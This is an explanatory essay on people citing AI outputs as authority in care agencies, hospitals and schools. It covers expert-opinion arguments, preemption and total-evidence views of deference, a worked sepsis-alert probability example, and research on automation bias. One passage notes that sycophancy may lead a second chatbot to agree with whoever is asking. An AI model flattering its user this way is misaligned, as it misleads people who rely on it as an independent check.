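# AI Outputs as Appeals to Authority in Workplaces, Hospitals and Schools

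## What it means to appeal to an AI output

A person appeals to an AI output when they offer what an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced as a reason for others to believe or do something. The output can be a score, a warning, a classification or a written answer. People make such appeals in workplaces, hospitals and schools, often to settle a disagreement they would otherwise have to argue out or take to a more experienced colleague.

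In an invented case, a home-care agency uses scheduling software to set the length of each visit. The software allots twenty-five minutes to a client who had a fall two weeks ago and now needs a hoist to get out of bed. The care worker tells her supervisor that this is too short. The supervisor checks the screen and replies, "It's twenty-five minutes. The system says so." The worker takes the matter to the branch manager.

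Disputes of this kind have three parties: the person who cites the output (the supervisor), the person they cite it against (the care worker) and the person who decides (the branch manager). One person can fill two of these roles. If the worker had taken her objection only to her supervisor, the supervisor would have both cited the output and ruled on the objection. The software is not a party, because it has no stake in the visit and nobody can hold it accountable for a bad one.

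The supervisor's move is popularly called "the computer says no". Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, describe the television sketch the phrase comes from. A hospital clerk proposes a joint replacement for a child who has come in for a routine procedure, and when the mother protests, the clerk replies with the phrase. It now refers to any institutional decision that staff justify by citing a computer's output instead of a judgement that a person is accountable for.

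People mostly appeal to four kinds of AI output. A predictive score is a number that estimates something nobody yet knows, such as a patient's risk of getting worse or a job applicant's likely performance. An alert interrupts someone when a score or measurement crosses a threshold that someone has set. The absence of an alert can also mislead, because people tend to overlook what an automated system did not flag (part of what researchers call automation bias). A detector verdict classifies something that already exists, as when software labels a student's essay as machine-written. A generated answer is a chatbot's written reply to a question, and it depends on how the user worded the question.

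AI outputs are used in similar relationships between workers and managers, clinicians and administrators, and students and teachers. The manager, administrator or teacher usually has more power to decide, but the other person often knows more about the case. For example, the care worker has used the hoist, the nurse has seen the patient, and the student knows how the essay was written.

### The argument from expert opinion

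The supervisor's reply has a form that logicians have studied for centuries under the name of the argument from authority. Where the authority rests on knowledge, they call it the argument from expert opinion. Douglas Walton (2014), in *On a razor's edge*, gives several versions of it, which come to this:

- Source S is an expert in domain D.
- S asserts that p.
- The claim p falls within D.
- Therefore, p is plausible.

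Logic textbooks traditionally listed the appeal to authority as a fallacy. Walton objects that people cannot manage without the word of doctors, scientists and other specialists, and that many real examples are reasonable. He treats the argument as defeasible, meaning that it holds unless contrary evidence emerges. It becomes a fallacy when someone presents the expert's word as beyond question or exploits a layperson's fear of seeming presumptuous.

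Walton discusses Moti Mizrahi, who argues that an expert's say-so is weak support at best, because studies have found experts to be only slightly more accurate than chance. Walton replies that Mizrahi has reduced the argument to "the expert says p, therefore p" and left out the premises that give it any strength. This reply is only partly satisfying, since stating the premises carefully doesn't make a source with a poor record more reliable. But the premises do show what to check, and checking should be easier with software. An agency can compare a year of predicted visit lengths with the actual ones, while few people have ever kept such a record of a human supervisor's hunches.

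Walton, following the philosopher John Pollock, distinguishes two ways to attack the argument. A rebutter gives a reason to think that the conclusion is false. An undercutter gives a reason to think that the evidence does not support the conclusion, which may still be true. In Pollock's example of an undercutter, an object looks red, but a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its appearance no longer shows that it is. The care worker has a rebutter if she has timed her last four visits at forty minutes, and an undercutter if she can say only that the software has no record of the hoist. The undercutter should be enough to reopen the question, even though she cannot yet say how long the visit should be.

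### Six questions to ask of an AI output

Walton pairs the argument with six critical questions. He wrote them for human experts, so they need to be adapted somewhat before anyone can apply them to software.

| Question | Asked of a human expert | Asked of an AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is this person as an expert? | Which system and version produced the output, and how often is it wrong? |
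| Field | Does the claim belong to the expert's field? | On which people and tasks did anyone test the system, and is this case like them? |
| Opinion | What exactly did the expert assert? | What question did the system receive, and what was the whole output? |
| Trustworthiness | Is the expert honest, unbiased and careful? | Who built and configured the system, with what interests, and is the person citing it reporting it fairly? |
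| Consistency | Do other experts agree? | Do sources that would not share the system's mistakes agree? |
| Backup evidence | What evidence supports the claim? | What data lie behind the output, and who can check them? |

Suppose the twenty-five minutes is an average of past visits to clients in the same care category. The supervisor's appeal is then weakest on the opinion question, because the output is about how long such visits usually take, while the dispute is about how long this client's visit will take with a hoist. The output may be accurate and still not support the supervisor's claim.

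The opinion question matters even more with chatbots, because the person citing the answer usually also wrote the question. In *appeal to aithority*, the programmer Mark Seemann (2025) points out that someone who displays a chatbot's answer as proof may have asked five or six times before getting one they liked, or may have cropped leading instructions out of the screenshot. His essay offers no measurements, but Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested the effect of wording in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They had four language models from 2024 and 2025 assign blame in 2,939 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits to a story changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the models would change. Retelling the same events from another point of view changed 24.3%. When the researchers set the task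 in three different ways, a model reached the same verdict all three times in only 35.7% of cases. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, because one set-up produced free-form advice that another model had to sort into verdicts, and two people doing the same sorting agreed only 66% of the time.

Wording matters much less when a question has a settled answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models correctly answered 97% to 99% of questions from the American law school admission test, whether or not the prompt told them to act as an expert or use a fixed format. So "which question was it asked?" matters most in disputes about blame, fairness or conduct, where people are also most tempted to cite an outside verdict.

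Someone who doubts an AI's answer may naturally consult a second AI. A second opinion is useful among human experts because two experts are unlikely to make the same mistake, but AI models often do. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three well-known models had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Using better models does not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. When a supervisor says that two chatbots agree, the second chatbot therefore adds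 some support, but much less than an independent source would.

Many systems now supply a reason along with the output, and that reason can be mistaken for backup evidence. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that an apparent explanation can win people's trust even when its content is random and unrelated to the output. The care worker needs the visit records behind the average, and someone with the access and time to look at them.

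Walton uses a computer model of argument called Carneades to assign the burden of proof for these questions. The person citing the expert must produce backup evidence if the objector asks for it, or lose the argument. An objector who says that the expert is unreliable, or that other experts disagree, must bring evidence for that claim. This is sensible for human experts, whose qualifications and reputations are fairly public. It is harder on someone who objects to commercial software, because the vendor or the employer holds its error records.

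All this assumes that software can fill the expert's place in the argument, which philosophers dispute. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that it cannot, because expertise requires an understanding that AI systems lack. On their view, the expert is the system combined with a person who has learned to use it well. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think the comparison with experts requires less, since people can have reason to believe an AI system that is not an expert in the full sense. This weaker claim is enough for a dispute like the one at the care agency. The branch manager needs to know whether the software's estimate is better evidence than the worker's, and she can judge that without deciding whether the software understands anything about hoists.

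### Knowing better and being in charge

People can use "the system says so" to support an estimate that a visit will take about twenty-five minutes, or an instruction that the worker must leave after twenty-five minutes. The estimate appeals to epistemic authority, a source's claim to be believed because it is better placed to know. The instruction appeals to positional authority, the right to be obeyed that comes with a role in an organisation, whether or not the person in the role knows better.

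Walton and Koszowy (2014), in *Two Kinds Of Arguments From Authority In The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy*, illustrate the difference with a doctor. She draws on medical knowledge when she advises a patient on medication, but her decision to revoke an elderly patient's driving licence is binding because she is a licensed physician. They give positional authority (which they call administrative) its own argument: an authority in this institution says that I should do something, therefore I should do it. This argument also has its own test questions: whether I come under the institution, whether the order applies to my circumstances, whether I have understood it correctly, and whether the person really holds the position. These questions don't test whether the authority is right about the facts.

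Walton and Koszowy suggest that many bad appeals to authority rely on confusing an expert's opinion with a boss's order. An order seems less open to question than an opinion, and defying a boss carries penalties, so someone who hears an expert's opinion as an order will question it less than they should. When the care worker brings evidence about how long the visit takes, which is the right reply to an estimate, the supervisor treats it as a refusal to follow the rota.

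Neither kind of authority is the same as trust. Philosophers commonly hold that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a person who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks, but the clock has not betrayed them. The care worker relies on the software for her rota, but if she trusts anyone, it is the manager who promised her that visits would be long enough.

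People can also comply without trusting. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, observe that employees may have to follow a system's recommendations while distrusting it, or may trust its advice without accepting its right to direct them. Survey evidence loosely fits this. Among 610 people whom Milella and Cabitza questioned in Italy between 2022 and 2024, general trust in automation correlated only weakly (0.16) with choosing a navigation system's route over a friend's. The scenarios were hypothetical, and a single question is a rough measure. Even so, a manager who sees that staff follow the software nearly every time cannot conclude that they believe it. Some may be deferring, which means adopting its judgement in place of their own or giving it extra weight, while others may just be avoiding trouble.

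Yasseri and colleagues use a hypothetical example to distinguish AI software from the authority of its outputs. An AI system recommends how to divide up work. In one office the recommendation is a suggestion that staff can object to, and a manager has the final say. In another it takes effect by default, and employees must justify any override, meaning a decision not to follow the output. An employee in the first office can disagree before the work is assigned, while one in the second has to find the time and evidence to change an assignment that already stands. The offices therefore differ in contestability, a person's practical ability to challenge an output and get a wrong one changed, even though their software can be identical, with the same accuracy and the same mistakes.

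The added authority in the second office comes from a rule that people wrote, so Yasseri and colleagues place responsibility with those who set up, run and oversee the arrangement. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which deals with research teams, notes that whoever controls which options and evidence reach a decision-maker can shape the decision even without having the final say. It counts human approval as substantive only when the person approving can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. By that test, a branch manager who sees the figure of twenty-five minutes and an "approve" button, but no visit records or note about the hoist, is only nominally in charge of the rota.

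## When an AI output deserves deference

The branch manager in the home-care dispute has to decide how much weight to give the software's estimate relative to the care worker's. If the software has predicted visit lengths better than her staff for years, she might follow it every time, even when a worker who knows the client says it is wrong. The best argument for this policy comes from philosophers writing about human authorities, and some of them now apply it to AI.

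### The track-record argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the argument about political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, calls it the track-record argument. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On questions of this kind, the source is right more often than I am.
2. If I mix my own reasons with its verdict, I will sometimes depart from the verdict, and my accuracy will fall below the source's.
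3. I should form my beliefs in the way that makes me right most often.
4. Therefore, the source's verdict should replace my own reasons.

Philosophers call this replacement "preemption". It goes further than ordinary respect for an expert, because the person's own reasons no longer count, however good they seem to her. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) allows that an object such as a satellite navigation system can have this authority, although she thinks a person who deliberately guides others has a stronger kind.

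Extra information often doesn't help, which makes the second premise more plausible than it sounds. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions the software gets 90 right and a worker gets 80, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 26 questions, and the software will be right on 18 of those. A worker who always followed the software would get 90 right, compared with about 85 for one who settled each disagreement by tossing a coin.

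### How reliable AI systems have become

The first premise is now easy to support for many well-defined tasks, and much of the evidence comes from medical diagnosis. In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of a tool that diagnoses patients step by step. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, and Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that it solved 83% of them. The tool also chose tests with a lower estimated cost, but International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that all these results came from a controlled simulation.

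AI's lead over doctors is smaller on more ordinary cases. *Performance evaluation of large language models* compared five chatbots with fifteen junior emergency doctors, using the records of 154 real patients from a Chinese hospital in early 2025. DeepSeek-V3 got the main diagnosis right in 90% of cases, ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 in 86%, and the doctors in 77.5%. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, more experienced doctors scored 92% and three versions of ChatGPT scored 97% to 99%, but the study found no clear evidence that the models were superior. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores probably understate what AI can do now.

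Critics say that such contests favour the software. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out that doctors and models typically read the same summary, written by another clinician. Doctors normally question and examine the patient themselves, so a text-only test leaves out part of their skill. The paper also calls the studies' conclusions scientifically invalid, which seems too strong. A model that reads a chart better than a doctor is useful wherever a decision depends on the chart, and the Microsoft tool at least had to choose its own tests. But the studies mostly show who does better with the same text, and doctors at the bedside have more information to work with.

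A system's high average accuracy also gives little guidance about a particular case. A radiographer learns to recognise when a scan is going wrong, for example because the patient has stopped holding their breath. AI systems rarely give such signs, as *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) explains. They become less reliable on cases unlike their training data, but the user often cannot tell which cases those are, and a system can give a wildly wrong answer with high confidence.

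The size of the AI's lead in accuracy also matters. Jäger remarks that we would not normally treat someone who is right 80% of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. The track-record argument works for any lead, but when the lead is this small, the user gives up almost no accuracy by trusting herself, and a slight measurement error could mean that she is the more accurate of the two.

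### What the user knows and the source does not

The second premise holds for the worker who tosses a coin, because she has no idea in which disagreements she is likely to be right. Suppose instead that she overrules the software in only eight of the 26 disagreements, where she has seen something it has no record of, and that she is right in six of the eight. She now gets 94 answers right, more than the software gets alone. So a less reliable person can improve on a more reliable source if she can pick out its mistakes.

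Jäger makes a similar objection with a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who once trained as a pilot. Bocheński had carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet when his instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, and left without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, and may well have been right to, but even an experienced instructor could have missed something his pupil had considered.

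Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, accepts this limit and defends a narrower kind of preemption. He imagines Sara, a pupil who learns that Einstein rejected the everyday idea that two events either are or are not simultaneous. Her own experience supports the everyday idea, but Einstein had the same experience and reasoned about it better. If Sara adds her experience to his verdict, she either counts the same evidence twice or weighs it less well than he did. The argument applies only to evidence the expert has already considered, so she could still use an observation that Einstein lacked. Grundmann (2026), in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, has since defended preemption against its ten most common objections.

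Grundmann also restricts preemption to questions on which the expert has the better method. An astronomer can predict a comet's return far better than a layperson, but is no better at seeing whether the comet is in the sky tonight. A patient in pain can reject a physician's claim, based on a brain scan, that she feels none. This restriction helps people who object to AI outputs, because they are often the ones who can check for themselves. It doesn't help someone who finds an output absurd but cannot say why. Relativity also sounds absurd to beginners, so Grundmann thinks a layperson needs some other reason to reject an expert's judgement. Jäger lists a few that Grundmann has proposed, such as disagreement among experts or a logical mistake.

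Critics of preemption doubt that double counting is always a mistake. Jäger imagines someone who learns that an expert shares her belief and her reason for it. The expert's agreement is new information because it suggests that the reason is good. Users of many AI systems cannot tell whether their own reason played any part in the output, so they cannot take agreement as support for that reason.

Keren raises a different problem in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*. Raz illustrated his argument with advice about shares, which an investor can only sell or keep. A believer can also suspend judgement, which at least avoids error when she and the expert disagree. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgement too, so the believer still does best by copying the expert. Her reply suits a system that reports a probability or declines to answer, but it suits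 a simple alert less well, because an alert that either sounds or stays silent cannot show that the evidence is inconclusive.

The third premise makes accuracy the only goal. Jäger objects that good teachers want pupils to understand where their own reasoning went wrong, which pupils cannot do if they just swap it for the teacher's answer. Constant deference can also make users less accurate over time, an effect left out because the argument covers only one question at a time. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers and their own tasks as they relied more on AI. People who lose that knowledge will find it harder to notice the system's mistakes.

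### The output as one reason among others

The main rival to preemption is the total-evidence view, which treats an expert's verdict as a weighty reason to be added to one's own. Dougherty (2014), in *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, compares the weighing to calculating a student's final grade. In his example, Maria, an expert, is 80% confident of a claim, and he is 90% confident on the same evidence. If her opinion should count twice as much as his, he should end up at (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3, or about 83%. Dougherty thinks people should almost never give their own reasoning zero weight, though he accepts that thinking a question through is sometimes not worth the time. A manager with two hundred visits to schedule has that practical reason to accept most estimates unexamined, but it no longer applies once a worker raises a specific objection.

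Averaging makes sense when two people have judged the same evidence. It can mislead when they have different evidence, because two independent signs of the same thing should make a person more confident than either alone.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) develops a total-evidence view for AI systems. It starts from the idea of an artificial epistemic authority, an AI system reliable enough to stand to its users roughly as an expert stands to a layperson. The philosopher Rico Hauswald has argued that some AI systems may qualify. He takes authority to depend on being better placed to provide reliable knowledge, so a system would not need beliefs or intentions. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) opposes Hauswald's proposal to revise the standard view to admit large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Mizrahi argues that they cannot be epistemic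 authorities if they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. Accountability matters when something goes wrong, but it seems less relevant to whether an output is likely to be true, since people sensibly believe thermometers, which aren't accountable either.

Lange thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI. An AI system shows no hesitation or self-doubt, and its good record may lead users to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. He therefore proposes that users defer to a system of proven reliability unless they have one of four grounds for withholding or reconsidering deference:

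- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

In practice this rule is similar to Grundmann's, despite the different labels. Under both, the user follows a reliable source by default and stops when she has relevant information that the source probably lacked. They differ mainly on evidence that the source did consider, which Grundmann tells the user to set aside and Lange lets her keep.

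The four grounds also differ in who can use them. Showing a domain mismatch or a recurring error usually takes records that the vendor or the employer holds. A source that disagrees has to be independent, which a second chatbot often is not, and sycophancy may lead it to agree with whoever is asking. The fourth ground is the most widely available because it depends on knowing something about the case. The care worker can use it if she knows about the hoist, even if the software is better than she is at predicting visits in general.

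Lange concludes that few current systems easily meet his standard, which requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to notice when there is reason for doubt. He thinks narrow medical-imaging systems come closest. The diagnostic results of 2026 make the accuracy requirement easier to satisfy. The other two requirements depend mostly on how a hospital or employer sets up and monitors the software, so a better model does not automatically meet them.

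### A sepsis alert in numbers

Lange does not say how much new evidence should change the user's belief, but probability theory provides a way to calculate it. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a ward has 1,000 patients like the one in question, and 10% of them have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The ward's software has a sensitivity of 80%, so it raises an alert for 80 of the 100 patients with sepsis. Its specificity is 85%, so it raises no alert for 85% of the other 900 patients and a false alert for the remaining 135.

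The software flags a patient for sepsis, but a nurse finds him warm, talking normally and eating his lunch. Suppose that 20% of patients with sepsis look this well, compared with 80% of patients without it. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.25. A ratio below 1 is evidence against sepsis, and a ratio above 1 is evidence for it.

| What the nurse knows | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis | Chance of sepsis |
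|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The alert sounded | 80 | 135 | 37% |
| The alert sounded and the patient looks well | 16 | 108 | 13% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds, the number of patients with sepsis divided by the number without it. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The starting odds are 100/900, or about 0.111. The alert's likelihood ratio is its sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate, 0.80/0.15, or about 5.33. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.593, or a 37% chance. Multiplying those odds by 0.25 gives about 0.148, or a 13% chance.

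Even after an alert, a patient on this ward probably doesn't have sepsis. Most alerts are false because far more patients don't have the condition than do. The software catches 80% of cases, which someone could mistake for an 80% chance of sepsis after an alert. The nurse's observation then lowers the chance nearly to what it was before the alert. She can question the alert without showing that the software is faulty or disputing its published accuracy.

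All this assumes that the patient's appearance is independent evidence. Patients who look well must be as likely to trigger the alert as those who don't, both among patients with sepsis and among those without it. If the software had already used a note in the record about the patient's appearance to reach a well-calibrated probability of 37%, the nurse should stay at 37%. Multiplying by 0.25 would count the same observation twice and make a patient in real danger look fairly safe.

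A bare alert is harder to interpret. If the software took the patient's appearance into account and still raised the alert, his other readings must have been worrying enough to outweigh it, so the chance of sepsis may be well above 13%. The nurse would need to know what share of patients who look well but trigger the alert have sepsis. The hospital can find this out from its records, but she can't work it out from the overall sensitivity and specificity. What the nurse sees often partly overlaps with the software's data, because a patient who looks well also tends to have the normal pulse and blood pressure that the software uses.

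Zagzebski's version of preemption, read literally, would keep the nurse's estimate at 37% whether or not the software had seen her evidence. Grundmann's version would let her use her evidence if the software had not seen it, and so would Lange's fourth ground. But that ground covers weak evidence as well as strong. If the nurse had noticed something with a likelihood ratio of 0.9, the chance would fall only from 37% to about 35%, and she would have little reason to override the alert. So someone who objects to an output needs to say both that the system lacked their evidence and roughly how much that evidence should matter.

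### The question the system answered

Even when the software gives the correct probability of sepsis, a doctor still has to weigh the benefit and harm of treatment. Treating a patient who has sepsis brings a benefit, B, and treating one who doesn't causes a harm, H. If the chance of sepsis is p, treatment is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means p is greater than H / (H + B). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that for most patients the benefit is nine times the harm. The doctor should then treat them if their chance of sepsis is above 10%. For a patient on dialysis, to whom the usual large volumes of fluid can be dangerous, the benefit might be only three times the harm, which raises the threshold to 25%. On these figures, the doctor should treat most patients who have a 13% chance of sepsis, but not a dialysis patient with the same chance.

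Measured performance also differs between the two questions. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) argues that AI has become very good at diagnosis but that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. If that gap closes, a system's advice on treatment will deserve more deference, but someone will still have to tell it about the dialysis, and the patient may weigh a risky treatment differently from the doctor.

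A forecast settles even less when a dispute is about fairness. Suppose a school's software gives a student a 30% chance of passing an advanced mathematics course, and three in ten students with that score do pass. A teacher who cites the score to keep her out may be right about her chances. But even a more accurate forecast would not determine whether she should be allowed to try, because that depends on how the school weighs the chance of success against the harm of failing, and on whether other students get to take similar risks.

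Similarly, the care agency's software may correctly predict that the visit will take twenty-five minutes because care workers rush to keep to their rotas. The care worker can accept that prediction and still argue that a client who needs a hoist should have forty.

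## Automation bias: why people give way without being told to

People often act on an AI output without weighing it, even when nobody has ordered them to. Researchers call this automation bias when the output is wrong, and it can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor treats a patient for sepsis because of a false alert and disregards signs that the patient is well. An error of omission is missing a problem because no alert sounded. The software in the sepsis example misses 20 of every 100 patients with sepsis, and a nurse who checks only the patients it flags will miss those 20 too.

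Following wrong advice is not always a sign of bias, since people who sensibly defer to a more accurate source will still sometimes be misled. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes automation bias more narrowly, as following a wrong recommendation because the user did not notice or consider available information that it is wrong. An experiment on automation bias therefore has to show both that people followed wrong advice and that they could have known it was wrong.

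### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied people who monitored simulated flights with an automated aid that was usually right. Participants missed events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed some of its wrong prompts even though other instruments contradicted them. *Black Box Warning*, an article about AI in infectious-disease medicine, quotes the conclusion of Skitka's team that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed two decades of such research and explained many of the findings by where people direct their attention.

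Doctors made similar mistakes long before chatbots. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of cases in which a computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from patients' heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of them, and in 10% they gave unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers now usually measure automation bias by planting errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds the clearest estimate in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

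| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could have spotted the AI's errors from the images in front of them, and the experienced ones did so more often. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to hospitals because the AI product was simulated.

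Even doctors who have studied AI's weaknesses can be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the rest, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Because only half their cases came with flawed advice, the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points.

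The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether bad advice was worse than none. Other research suggests it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made participants less accurate than they were unaided.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave compared people who could use a chatbot with people who could not, using puzzles in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven such puzzles. Two-thirds of them could ask a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer on some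 puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others. Participants without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

Participants opened the chat on about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed a correct answer 93% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time. The 80% covers only people who chose to ask, perhaps because they were stuck, but it is still striking because anyone can check these answers with simple arithmetic. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption "cognitive surrender".

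AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose a model that nearly always got these questions wrong. In their first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it.

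These film questions are a weaker test of bias than the puzzles, because participants could not check the answers and had no particular reason to expect a bad model. But they could always say they didn't know, and most of those without AI advice had no better basis for answering. Being willing to admit not knowing matters a great deal in a dispute. A branch manager may find it harder to accept that nobody yet knows how long the visit takes when her screen already shows "25 minutes" than when it is blank.

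### Why people give way

The oldest explanation is that people accept answers to save the effort of checking them. Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy effortful thinking used the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong. In their third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the control group, so many people can catch errors they would otherwise let through. Money alone seems to help less. Marcoccia and colleagues paid ten cents for each correct answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one. With reminders before every question, the share of correct answers among people with AI rose only from 11% to 16%, though many of them may have had no better answer.

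*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check. Some users cannot check at all. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites Wagner and colleagues' observation that officials may "rubber stamp" a computer's decision because they lack the time, context or skills to do anything else. This looks like laziness, but urging them to think harder would not help.

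Parasuraman and Manzey emphasised divided attention, an explanation that applies best to errors of omission. People with several jobs to do look away from the one that a machine seems to be handling. The chatbot experiments provide little evidence about this, because their participants dealt with one question at a time and had nothing else to monitor. A nurse with eight patients, or a supervisor with a whole rota to fill, is closer to the pilots in the early research.

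People may also defer to AI because they believe machines are objective or more knowledgeable than themselves. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, from November 2026, considers how the "reasoning" that chatbots display might strengthen this belief. It argues that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble human thought and lead users to see the system as something that can reason. Users then defer to it if they also think it reasons better than they do. The second condition is necessary because people don't defer to everyone who can reason. They wouldn't ask just anyone to calculate a drug dose, for example. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it does not test either claim.

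*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, June 2026) offers some support. In the experiment, 165 people in Russia answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. Another group heard six actors on a video call give the same answer, which went against common moral norms on 12 of the dilemmas. Two more groups heard a synthetic voice they believed was an AI system. One of these groups heard only its answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of justification. The bare answers swayed people less than the actors did, but the answers with reasons swayed them about as much as the actors. In interviews, some people who had heard only bare answers dismissed the system as soulless or badly trained, while some who had heard its reasons thought it well informed about ethics.

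The experiment has two weaknesses. The actors gave no reasons, so a human who offered the same justifications might have been just as persuasive. The paper also describes its measure of conformity confusingly. It scores conformity by distance from reference answers derived from the control group, and treats a small distance as strong conformity. That makes sense only if the reference answers were the opposite of the control group's. The interviews suggest that the researchers interpreted their results correctly, but the comparison needs repeating.

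The last explanation is diffused responsibility. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* notes that decision-makers may follow a computer's advice in the hope of sharing the blame if things go wrong. The evidence for this is less direct than the evidence for saved effort. *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, the registration for the Pakistani trial, lists diffused responsibility among the possible causes, but the trial's main results compare only the doctors' accuracy. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer to others for their decisions. That fits the explanation, but being answerable also gives people a reason to put in more effort.

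### When people reject good advice

People can also give AI too little weight. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it predicted better than humans did, which they called algorithm aversion. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 American doctors on written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with a chatbot scored 76% and doctors without one scored 74%, while the chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without one. Some doctors may have gained little from the chatbot because they rejected its good answers, and others because they asked it poor questions.

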